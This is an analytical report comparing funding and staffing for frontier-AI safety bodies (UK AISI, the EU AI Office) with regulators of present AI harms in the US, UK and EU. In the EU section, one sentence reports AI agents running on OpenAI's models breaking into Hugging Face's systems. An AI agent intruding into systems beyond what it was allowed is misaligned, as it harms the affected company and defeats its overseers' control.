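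The official explanations do not mention a trade-off with AI testing either. The order, the Justice Department's opinion and the FTC's statement rest on the Constitution, the wording of statutes, and the burden on employers and businesses. The order also mentions agencies' "limited enforcement resources", and the FTC says in a footnote that its own are "better spent on pursuing claims that have stronger legal footing". Both are referring to using those resources for other law enforcement. More money would not have revived the cases, because the order's stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible.

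The agencies also abandoned disparate-impact cases that didn't involve AI. The EEOC dropped a class action that included a Pennsylvania man who lost his job after a background check found a teenage drug conviction. The FTC released car dealers from obligations over the prices they charged Black and Latino customers. A general objection to disparate impact explains all of these decisions, while competition from AI testing would explain only some.

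The cause of the staff cuts is less certain. The order did not require the EEOC to lose 224 full-time equivalents, and Congress reduced the agency's 2026 budget in the same law that funded CAISI. But the EEOC expected its spending on pay and benefits to fall by $27.5 million, and CAISI's entire $10 million would have covered only about a third of that.

A presidential order, two Justice Department opinions and a rewritten lending rule all required officials to study disparate impact closely and decide to use it less. Some critics might argue that frontier risk had already distracted the officials who should have defended the enforcement programmes. Distraction could explain why an agency neglected biased algorithms or never asked for more analysts, but it cannot easily explain these deliberate decisions.

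## How does UK spending on the AI Security Institute compare with spending on regulators?

Critics in the UK can point to a difference in scale. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into the body that became UK AISI, and ten months later it provided £10 million to prepare regulators for AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because UK AISI depends on government money, while most of the regulators that deal with biased, fraudulent or intrusive uses of AI charge fees to the organisations they oversee. The £10 million came on top of that income.

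### UK AISI's budget since 2023

A taskforce on the most capable AI models received the first £100 million as a starting sum, not a yearly budget, and became the institute in November 2023. Later figures cover financial years, which begin in April. They come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute as one of its directorates.

| Period | UK AISI's funding |
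|---|---|
| From April 2023 | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| 2025–26 | £66 million, raised during the year to £69 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year, as planned in 2025 |
| Announced in October 2026 | a further £120 million |

The budget of £60 million a year totals £240 million over the four years. DSIT (2025) said in a footnote to its research plans that this would "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 per cent, the flat budget would buy slightly less each year, and the last £60 million would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. In its spending plans for the current year, DSIT (2026) attributed the 13 per cent fall from £69 million to the same settlement. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025–26, according to DSIT's annual report.

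The official accounts do not reliably show how the institute grew before that. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* lists no research spending for it in 2024–25, stating that it "was established at the start of 2025-26", but it had been testing models since 2023. The apparent jump from nothing to £69 million between the two years therefore did not happen.

In October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced the extra £120 million, equal to half of the four-year settlement. If the government spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total.

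HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists three other sums under AI security: £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for cyber defence. With the institute's money, the total is £415 million. Much of this would pay for using AI to defend the country, and only part for studying the dangers of AI models. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the chancellor's whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, so the institute's share is about a sixth.

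### What did regulators get for AI?

The £10 million for regulators in February 2024 was part of a package of just over £100 million. According to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, regulators were to use it for research and practical tools to monitor risks and opportunities in their sectors, from telecoms and healthcare to finance and education. This could include new technical tools for examining AI systems, similar to what an investigator would need to test a hiring algorithm. Most of the package went elsewhere. ITPro's *The UK government wants to upskill regulators* described its other purpose as launching AI research centres, and UKTIN mentions centres for healthcare and chemical discovery. Within this package, regulators were therefore competing for money mainly with scientific research.

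In September 2025 the government followed with a smaller fund that had a different aim, the £2.7 million AI Capability Fund, run by DSIT's Regulatory Innovation Office. Ministers said in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* that it would help regulators "streamline the regulatory environment" and bring new technologies to market faster. Greenberg, in *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption*, described it as money for regulators to pilot AI systems themselves.

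| Money | Purpose | Does it help regulators police AI? |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million, February 2024 | Research, skills and tools for dealing with AI in each sector | Yes, in part |
| £800,000 of the 2025 fund | A digital library of rules for innovators, built by four regulators | Indirectly, by helping companies comply |
| £261,028 of the 2025 fund | Trials of AI for nuclear installations | Yes, for nuclear safety |
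| About £1.6 million, the rest of the 2025 fund | Projects such as faster clean-energy approvals and analysis of air accident reports | Mostly no: regulators would use AI in their own work |

The £800,000 went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the data protection, communications, competition and financial regulators. DRCF (2025) said the library would free companies "to focus on innovation while navigating compliance with confidence". The nuclear project is closer to supervision. The nuclear regulator planned to spend seven months using a "sandbox", a controlled trial, to work out how the industry could safely use AI for computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2025). Neither project would do much to help someone who had been refused a loan by an algorithm.

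The Treasury announced four sums for AI security in October 2026, none of them for a regulator that handles discrimination or privacy. The nearest thing is early work on another sandbox, for AI tools that defend computer networks. Ministers have also written to 19 regulators asking how they will enable AI-powered innovation. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation* lists the data protection and financial regulators among the recipients, but not the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law.

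The two funds total at most £12.7 million, about a fifth of the £60 million UK AISI receives in one year. This is a fair measure of what the government has spent specifically on preparing regulators for AI, but it doesn't show how much regulators can spend on AI. The £12.7 million supplements their much larger budgets, whereas the £60 million is the institute's whole research budget.

### Who pays the regulators?

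Four regulators handle most of the UK's work on present harms from AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions. Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, some of which use AI to decide whom to lend to or how much to charge. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law.

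| Regulator | Main source of income | Amount expected in 2026–27 | Could UK AISI take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Fees from organisations that handle personal data | about £121 million | No, except for small government grants |
| Ofcom | Fees from the companies it regulates | about £231 million | No, except for any government grants |
| FCA | Levies on financial firms | – | No |
| EHRC | A government grant from outside DSIT | – | Only if the Treasury moved money between departments |

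DSIT's figures for the ICO and Ofcom are both roughly a fifth higher than a year earlier, when the department expected about £100 million from the ICO's fees and £190 million from Ofcom. UK AISI's budget fell by 13 per cent in the same year, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the displacement claim were true. But this money has to cover everything the two regulators do, so fees can rise without any increase in the number of people who examine algorithms. Ofcom also manages the radio spectrum and sets standards for television, and the ICO deals with lost laptops and nuisance calls.

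Ministers set the ICO's charges through regulations, so fee funding does not make it fully independent of them. A government that wanted a weaker ICO could refuse to raise the charges. But the savings would go to the businesses that pay them, so DSIT could not spend the money on testing AI models.

The EHRC, the closest British counterpart to the EEOC, has no such protection. Its grant competes with every other demand on public money, so the £120 million for UK AISI could make a larger grant less likely. The same is true of the £60 million that the chancellor gave to a fund for British AI companies, and of any other item in the Budget. Showing displacement would require evidence that the Treasury had considered more money for the EHRC and chosen the institute instead.

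### Money inside DSIT

The competition could be more direct inside DSIT, because the department paid for UK AISI and also ran the 2025 fund for regulators. Its funding requests to Parliament put "AI", Ofcom and the ICO under a single heading for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, though the heading's description does not name UK AISI. The department also says that ministers may redeploy money that programmes do not spend during the year.

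UK budgeting rules limit such moves. DSIT lists the institute's budget under research and development, which it counts mainly as capital spending, whereas a regulator's staff and offices are day-to-day costs. A department generally needs the Treasury's agreement to pay day-to-day costs out of capital. The Treasury sometimes agrees, and this year DSIT moved £21.5 million from capital to day-to-day spending for cloud computing. A department also needs the Treasury's permission to use savings from ring-fenced budgets elsewhere, but UK AISI is not among the ring-fenced items that DSIT lists.

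The day-to-day budget under the shared heading rose from £88.3 million to £147.8 million in 2026–27. The increase includes £17.3 million that DSIT reports as "Data Protection", but £16.4 million of that is for digital inclusion and skills, such as helping people to get online. That leaves at most £0.9 million for present-harm work such as enforcement against misuse of data.

DSIT did not need to choose between UK AISI and regulators when the institute gained £3 million during 2025–26. The department increased its "other" research programmes by £83 million that year, and explained that it had found spare funds to reallocate. The institute's £3 million is still the nearest thing to a suspicious transfer, because DSIT does not say where it came from and it exceeds the £2.7 million that regulators received from the AI Capability Fund that year.

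A year later the institute's budget fell by £9 million, more than three times the size of the AI Capability Fund, and the spending plans show no matching increase for regulators' work on AI. The big increases were for building and using AI. DSIT gave its Digital Economy Unit an extra £150.3 million, two and a half times UK AISI's budget, mainly for publicly funded computing power and investment in British AI companies.

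The multi-year figures show the same pattern. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT's June 2025 settlement included £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the industry. That sum included £240 million for UK AISI, or 12 per cent. If regulators missed out on money for AI, it is more likely to have gone to the other 88 per cent than to UK AISI.

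These plans date from before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. The House of Commons now has a committee for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the programmes that share a spending limit may change. The next estimates should show whether the institute's £120 million is new money or comes partly from other programmes in its department.

### What parliamentary committees found

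Parliamentary committees have criticised the funding for regulators more than the funding for the institute. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", as SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported. This is the closest that a British parliamentary body has come to endorsing the critics' complaint. But the committee wanted the government to pay more attention to the opportunities of AI as well as to its near-term security and societal risks. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, it asked for faster funding of the central teams that support regulators, and for powers to investigate and punish for some regulators that lacked them. Money alone could not have provided those powers, which would need legislation.

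That May, the House of Commons science committee judged the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", particularly compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers. Tech Monitor reported that the committee wanted the next government to agree a larger amount with regulators. The comparison with revenues is rhetorical, since a regulator does not need to match the income of the firms it supervises. A count of the cases that regulators could not take on would have been stronger evidence.

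The same committee was just as demanding about frontier risk. According to Wired-Gov's summary, it called on the government to name any developers that had refused to let the institute test their models before release. The MPs who studied both agendas most closely before the 2024 election therefore wanted more done on both, and did not suggest cutting UK AISI's budget to pay for regulators.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises UK AISI's work but stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Most concern frontier risk, such as the lack of any legal power to examine a model before release or to block its release. Others would also matter to victims of present harms, including weak routes to compensation and poor protection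 for whistleblowers. The committee also recommended a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches. It treated these as parts of one strategy, which would make supporters of the two agendas allies in Parliament, although the agendas would still have to share the time that any new law required.

### The bill on the most powerful models

That time has not gone to a frontier-model bill. When the Conservative government announced the £10 million in February 2024, it also made a case for binding rules on the most advanced systems, but it left office without proposing any. Labour won the election that July with a promise to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the session. Researchers expected a bill soon and began to plan for it. *International Governance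 through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a set of proposals from Oxford, advised ministers to rely on foreign regulators' assurances where they could and to keep emergency powers for themselves.

The bill did not appear, and Centre Think Tank complained in *AI leadership requires legislation* (November 2025) that the UK still had no binding framework. It mentioned a broader AI regulation bill from Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, which had its second reading, the main debate on a bill's principles, in March 2024. A bill from an individual member rarely becomes law without government support, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

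Parliament found time for laws on present harms during the same period. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, pointed out in a letter to the science committee that the act lets the government give independent researchers access to data about online safety. The act also made it an offence to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. But legislating on a subject does not always strengthen protection. The result was mixed for people who face decisions by algorithm, because the act relaxed some of the limits on decisions that software makes without human involvement.

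Kendall's letter also described powers Ofcom already had under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom can watch tests of a platform's algorithms remotely, interview employees and carry out audits, all without waiting for a complaint. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. UK AISI has no comparable powers, so the present-harm agenda in the UK has much stronger legal powers behind it than the frontier-risk agenda, at least for online platforms.

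This record counts against the claim that frontier risk crowded present harms out of the legislative timetable. Ministers have also given reasons other than work on present harms for the delay to the frontier bill. At the 2026 Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his argument that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in the article thought that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can lead to a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban.

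Breese described legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. Some legislators may well see it that way, but Breese does not name a bill on either side that had to wait for one on the other. Not all supporters of a frontier bill want it to replace regulators' work. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie accepts that leaving AI to each sector's regulator works well for some issues, and proposes adding compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

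By December the government had decided to seek international agreement on common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a BBC interview on December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models. He spoke after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Reynolds argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This objection does not depend on how much time Parliament has for legislation.

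That autumn, ministers had nonetheless proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It conflicts less with Reynolds's position than it seems to, because ministers could choose not to use the power, while a testing law would bind every developer it covered. Adding a clause to a bill already before Parliament also takes much less time than passing a new bill.

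## How does the EU AI Office divide its staff?

The EU's AI Office does some model testing and some enforcement against present harms, while the UK assigns these to separate bodies. In mid-2026, about half of the Office's roughly 140 people worked in the two units that apply the AI Act, and most of the others worked on funding or promoting AI. The Digital Omnibus has made the Office responsible for many chatbots and platform algorithms as well as models. Both kinds of work are short of staff, but there is no sign in the published figures that either has grown by shrinking the other.

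### What the six units do

The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit regulate. The other four units are Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science.

As their names suggest, those four units mainly promote AI. The Office's tasks include funding AI and robotics research and giving companies advice and access to testing facilities, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* The Office also supports GenAI4EU, an initiative to find new uses for generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. Someone who manages robotics grants can't easily switch to questioning OpenAI about its safeguards, so the Office's total headcount is a poor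 measure of its capacity to enforce the law.

The safety unit is the EU's closest equivalent to UK AISI. It identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models. But the Commission's list of systemic risks is broader than the frontier-risk agenda. It includes "harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights" as well as loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents (Commission statement, quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

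The compliance unit works on the whole AI Act. EUbusiness reported at the Office's launch that the unit would coordinate the act's uniform application and enforcement across the EU, and contribute to investigations and penalties. The act regulates AI models and high-risk systems, bans some uses of AI, and requires labels on deepfakes. The same lawyer in the unit might answer a national authority's question about hiring software and work on a possible fine for a model developer.

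Much of the Office's guidance also concerns present harms. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, lists a dozen sets of guidelines that the Commission was preparing. Most were about high-risk systems, including how to classify them, report serious incidents and assess their effects on fundamental rights. Counting the compliance unit as frontier-risk staff would therefore count a good deal of work on discrimination and product safety as frontier-risk work.

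### How many people work in each unit?

The Office took two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, counted only about 85 staff, of whom about 30 were implementing the act. He called the Office "massively understaffed" (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024).

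By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission's website still gave "more than 125" in May 2026, so either recruitment had fallen behind or nobody had updated the number. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

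The counts from late July are slightly different. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the safety unit, which evaluates frontier models, at 36 people. A few days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at 71 combined, which leaves roughly 35 for the compliance unit.

| Part of the Office, June–July 2026 | Staff | Share of 140 |
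|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | 36 to just over 40 | 26 to 29 per cent |
| Regulation and Compliance | about 30 to 35 | 21 to 25 per cent |
| These two units together | 71 | 51 per cent |
| The other four units, advisers and management | about 70 | 49 per cent |

These shares combine a total from June with unit figures from July, so they could be wrong by a few percentage points. The gap between 36 and "over 40" might reflect departures, or a different way of counting vacancies and seconded staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times counted about 40 people in the safety unit in September. On any of these figures, the two regulating units are similar in size and together have roughly half of the office's staff.

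Public figures for the Office's budget are even less precise. Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, puts the budget at €46.5 million and compares it with UK AISI's initial £100 million. It doesn't say what period the €46.5 million covers, so the comparison shows only that the UK began with more money.

### The Digital Omnibus adds AI systems to the Office's work

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained software that can write text or produce images, and a system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The Office already supervised general-purpose models. The final text of the Digital Omnibus, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), also makes it the only supervisor of two large groups of systems:

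- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

Suppose an employer in Lyon uses software to rank job applicants. If a small company built the software on someone else's model, French authorities supervise that company. If the model's developer also built and sold the software, the AI Office supervises the developer. In both cases, French authorities supervise the employer, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The same complaint about age discrimination could therefore go to French authorities or the AI Office, depending on whether one company made both the model and the software.

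The Parliament and the Council kept some sensitive uses under national supervision even when one company makes both the model and the system. These uses include critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. AI in regulated products such as medical devices is another exception. The Commission had proposed only the exception for products, so the Office gained less work than the Commission had planned.

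Both agendas can apply to a single product, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its model, and Uuk notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Office must check whether OpenAI is managing the risk that its models help with weapons or cyberattacks. It must also check whether the chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine and, since December 2, whether it breaks the new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

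The Commission argued that combining this work would save effort. Staff who have evaluated a model already know a lot about the chatbot built on it, and companies would deal with one regulator instead of several. National authorities, some of which struggle to find specialists, could concentrate on other systems. The two agendas could plausibly help each other in these ways, but only if the Office has enough people to use what it learns.

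The new work could be considerable. The Office can demand a high-risk system's documentation, training data and, when necessary, source code. It will handle reports of serious incidents, and it must check some systems before they go on sale, though it has to delegate the tests to approved outside bodies. When a national authority asks the Office to investigate a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

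### Fifty-three posts, fifteen of them from existing staff

The European Commission estimated that the wider supervision would need 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to recruit 38 and find the other 15 within the Office. It said it couldn't move more because its staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act. The 15 would be five officials, five contract employees with legal or procedural expertise, three people to set up a European sandbox for AI systems, and two to manage IT tools.

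This plan is the best evidence of possible displacement inside the Office, but the Commission did not say which units the 15 people would come from. If they had been evaluating frontier models, the plan would take staff from that work to supervise chatbots and platforms, many of whose risks belong to the present-harm agenda. Most critics fear a shift in the other direction. If they had been writing guidelines on high-risk systems, the plan would move staff from one part of the present-harm agenda to another.

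The funding is easier to trace. The Commission put the cost at €11.9 million over 2026 and 2027. For 2027, it planned to take €6.3 million from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which promotes AI development and use. A government record therefore shows one AI programme paying for another, but the money comes from promoting AI, not from work on present harms or frontier risks. The Commission justified using the programme's money by saying that the amendment would itself help accelerate the development and use of AI in Europe.

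The Commission appears to be recruiting for the 38 new posts in its plan. McNeil reported on July 31 that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts and expected about 40 to become available across the safety and compliance units during 2027. The numbers are so close that these are probably the planned posts. If so, they are late, because the Commission had budgeted for the new contract staff to work six months in 2026.

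Forty more people would bring the two units to about 111 and, if the rest of the Office stayed the same size, raise their share of its staff from 51 to about 62 per cent. But their existing work would not gain staff. If the units gained 38 people and the new supervision took 53, they would have 56 people for everything else, down from 71, a fall of about a fifth. This is the worst case, because some of the 15 people moved to supervision could come from the units that promote AI instead, and some work on a company's model and its chatbot will overlap.

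Legislators tried to protect the Office from such a squeeze. Members of the European Parliament asked for adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law requires the Office to receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Like a US authorization, this provides no money by itself. The law's introductory text also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Commission planned to fill nearly all the posts with contract employees and seconded national experts.

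### Proposals for a much larger office

Voss wanted the safety and compliance units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. About seven months after that deadline, they had 71, and planned recruitment would bring them to little more than half his target. He compared the Office with the UK's institute, which had over 150 people at the time and no law to enforce. Voss wanted most of the extra capacity to go to the most advanced models, but also argued that the shortage was delaying work on banned uses of AI.

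The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts later made the same request in an open letter. Pour Demain's figure covers a narrower set of tasks than Voss's, so its proposal is more ambitious for frontier risk. It calls for more than four times the 36 people Stan counted.

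Neither proposal would be expensive compared with the budgets in Washington or London. The Commission expected to pay about €101,000 a year for each contract employee under the Omnibus plan. At that price, reaching Voss's target from the 71 staff of mid-2026 would add roughly €13 million a year, and reaching Pour Demain's from the 36 would add about the same. The Office has struggled to hire specialists, so recruiting them could be harder than funding them.

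The Commission has defended its capacity without adopting either target. In her answer to the Parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also provided support. She also said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. The Commission has also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to help with supervision. They add to the Office's knowledge but, as part-time advisers, can't run investigations.

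Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk reported that Voss complained enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. But more staff might not have solved that problem, because the AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release and it was unclear whether the Office could act.

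### A shortage more than a rivalry

The Office's AI Act staff has more than doubled, from about 30 in Voss's December 2024 count to 71 in mid-2026. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain it. There are no comparable yearly figures for each unit, so the safety unit may have grown faster because the Commission gave it posts intended for compliance, but nobody in this dispute has produced a staffing plan or transfer notice showing this.

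Missed deadlines affected both agendas. In late 2024 Voss complained that the Commission had consulted the public on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied, and that companies had waited months for a template for describing their training data. He also wrote that only a small team was working on the Office's code of practice for general-purpose models, so his praise for the code may not mean that frontier risk came first.

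The Office's outside advisers also had to wait. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups complained in April 2026 that the Commission had still not properly set up the AI Act's Advisory Forum, although applications had closed the previous September. The forum is meant to give campaigners a voice alongside companies and academics. The expert panel that helps to supervise models first met only around the time the Office's powers took effect in August. That panel might have started sooner if the Office had been favouring frontier risk.

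The AI Office's early enforcement covers more than catastrophic risk. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast reported that some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. But requests take much less work than full investigations, and the Office may have to choose between cases once companies' answers give it reasons to investigate.

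Most of those who want a larger office have not asked the Commission to move staff between present-harm and frontier-risk work. Voss complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act and then spread them across other tasks, including international coordination and AI for societal good. He thought those tasks deserved their own resources. Pour Demain's target of 160 people exceeds the Office's entire staff in mid-2026, so reassigning existing staff could not meet it.

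Pressure on the Office's staff is likely to grow in December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start to apply. The Commission will then decide how many staff check high-risk systems and how many evaluate models. According to a Council of the European Union document, the Commission told member states that the Office would remain part of the Commission and did not need to become a separate agency. The Commission can therefore move people between the two tasks without asking legislators to approve a new budget. Such a move would leave much less of a public record than a transfer between two American agencies.

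## Can EU countries enforce the rules on high-risk AI systems?

Most EU countries were not ready to enforce the high-risk rules on August 2, 2026, when the AI Act was originally due to apply them to uses such as hiring. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both required authorities, although the deadline had passed ten months earlier. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk duties by at least a year but kept the dates for general-purpose models. The legislative record suggests this was mainly because of late technical standards and pressure from business, though critics could see it as a choice to prioritise frontier risk.

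### Who enforces the rules in each country

Market surveillance authorities share the work with two other kinds of national body, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned mainly with extreme risks from AI. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that test certain products before sale. The other kind, which includes data protection authorities and ombudsmen, protects fundamental rights.

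Suppose that in 2028 a woman in Vienna suspects that a new hiring program rejected her because of her age. The market surveillance authority could obtain the supplier's technical documents and take action if the program broke the rules. A body that enforces discrimination law could use the same documents, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) requires it to request them through the market surveillance authority. In June 2026 Austria had 19 fundamental-rights bodies on the European Commission's list and no market surveillance authority. If that were still true in 2028, the 19 bodies could use only the powers they have under other laws.

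Article 70 of the AI Act requires governments to give their market surveillance and notifying authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, governments must reassess the authorities' needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission on the authorities' finances and staff by August 2, 2025, and must do so every two years after that. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the act, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them.

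### How many countries have named their authorities?

Governments had until August 2, 2025 to name both authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. That September, Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) found that only a few of the 18 countries it covered had named their authorities.

As of June 17, 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two, and six had neither. All 27 had named their fundamental-rights bodies, but a government could do that by listing existing organisations.

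Counts from other sources vary widely because they measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU and three neighbouring countries. But its database lists Austria and Belgium as having a central AI authority, while the June tracker listed neither as having appointed one. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much higher total, probably because it includes existing product inspectors of every kind.

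Denmark is hard to classify. The June tracker counts it among the nine because a Danish law named its authorities in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and that people had no national route for complaints. Both could be right if the Danish law covers only some of the AI Act's duties.

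Nine is therefore the most reliable figure for 2026, though it has probably risen since June. For example, the lower house of Poland's parliament passed a bill in June creating a new AI commission. The European Commission can start legal proceedings against countries that have not appointed a market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

### Four countries with different systems

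Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain have chosen different ways to organise enforcement. The table shows their position in June 2026, based on the Future of Life Institute's tracker.

| Country | Who would check AI systems | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mainly the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy | The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, but parliament had not passed it |
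| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a new National AI Office planned to coordinate them | The government named the 15 bodies in 2025 |
| Netherlands | Ten existing authorities, including the data protection and financial regulators | The government published a draft law in April 2026 |
| Spain | A specialised AI agency founded in 2023, together with other regulators | The agency existed, but the law to complete the system was still a draft |

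Naming an authority does not necessarily give it all the powers it needs. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) listed Ireland among ten countries where laws defining the authorities' powers and setting penalties were still proposals.

The tracker has no staff or budget figures for any of the four, and such figures would be difficult to compare. If each of Ireland's 15 bodies hired two AI specialists, the country would have 30, but the body that received a complaint about hiring software might have only two. Spain could put 30 people in one agency. In both countries, many of the people handling such complaints would also do other work. The governments' reports under Article 70 would be the best source, especially if they separated AI posts from the rest of each regulator's staff.

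Doubts about regulators' resources predate the AI Act. Christoph notes that critics have accused some national data protection authorities of having too few resources and of applying EU privacy law inconsistently. Because that law is not about frontier models, the complaints suggest that some governments would have underfunded AI inspectors even if the EU had never regulated them.

### Separate budgets, with some shared staff

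National governments pay for their own authorities, while the EU budget pays for the AI Office. If the German parliament refused to fund 20 AI posts at the Federal Network Agency, the money would stay in Germany's budget and the AI Office would gain nothing. Cutting the AI Office's budget would not pay for inspectors in Dublin or Madrid either. Countries contribute to the EU budget, but the amount depends mainly on the size of their economies, not on how many AI inspectors they employ.

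The Digital Omnibus keeps these budgets separate. Fines that the AI Office imposes on companies under its new powers over AI systems go into the EU's general budget. The office can also make a company that broke the rules pay for the investigation. Neither takes money from a national authority.

Staff are less separate, because national authorities must help the AI Office when it needs them, including with inspections in their countries. The office can also appoint experts and auditors from national authorities, if those authorities agree. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could receive more of these requests than most countries. An Irish specialist who spent a month helping to inspect a chatbot company would have less time for enforcing the rules on hiring software.

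That would hurt the work on hiring but not necessarily help the frontier-risk agenda, because the inspection might also concern a present harm.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
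| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
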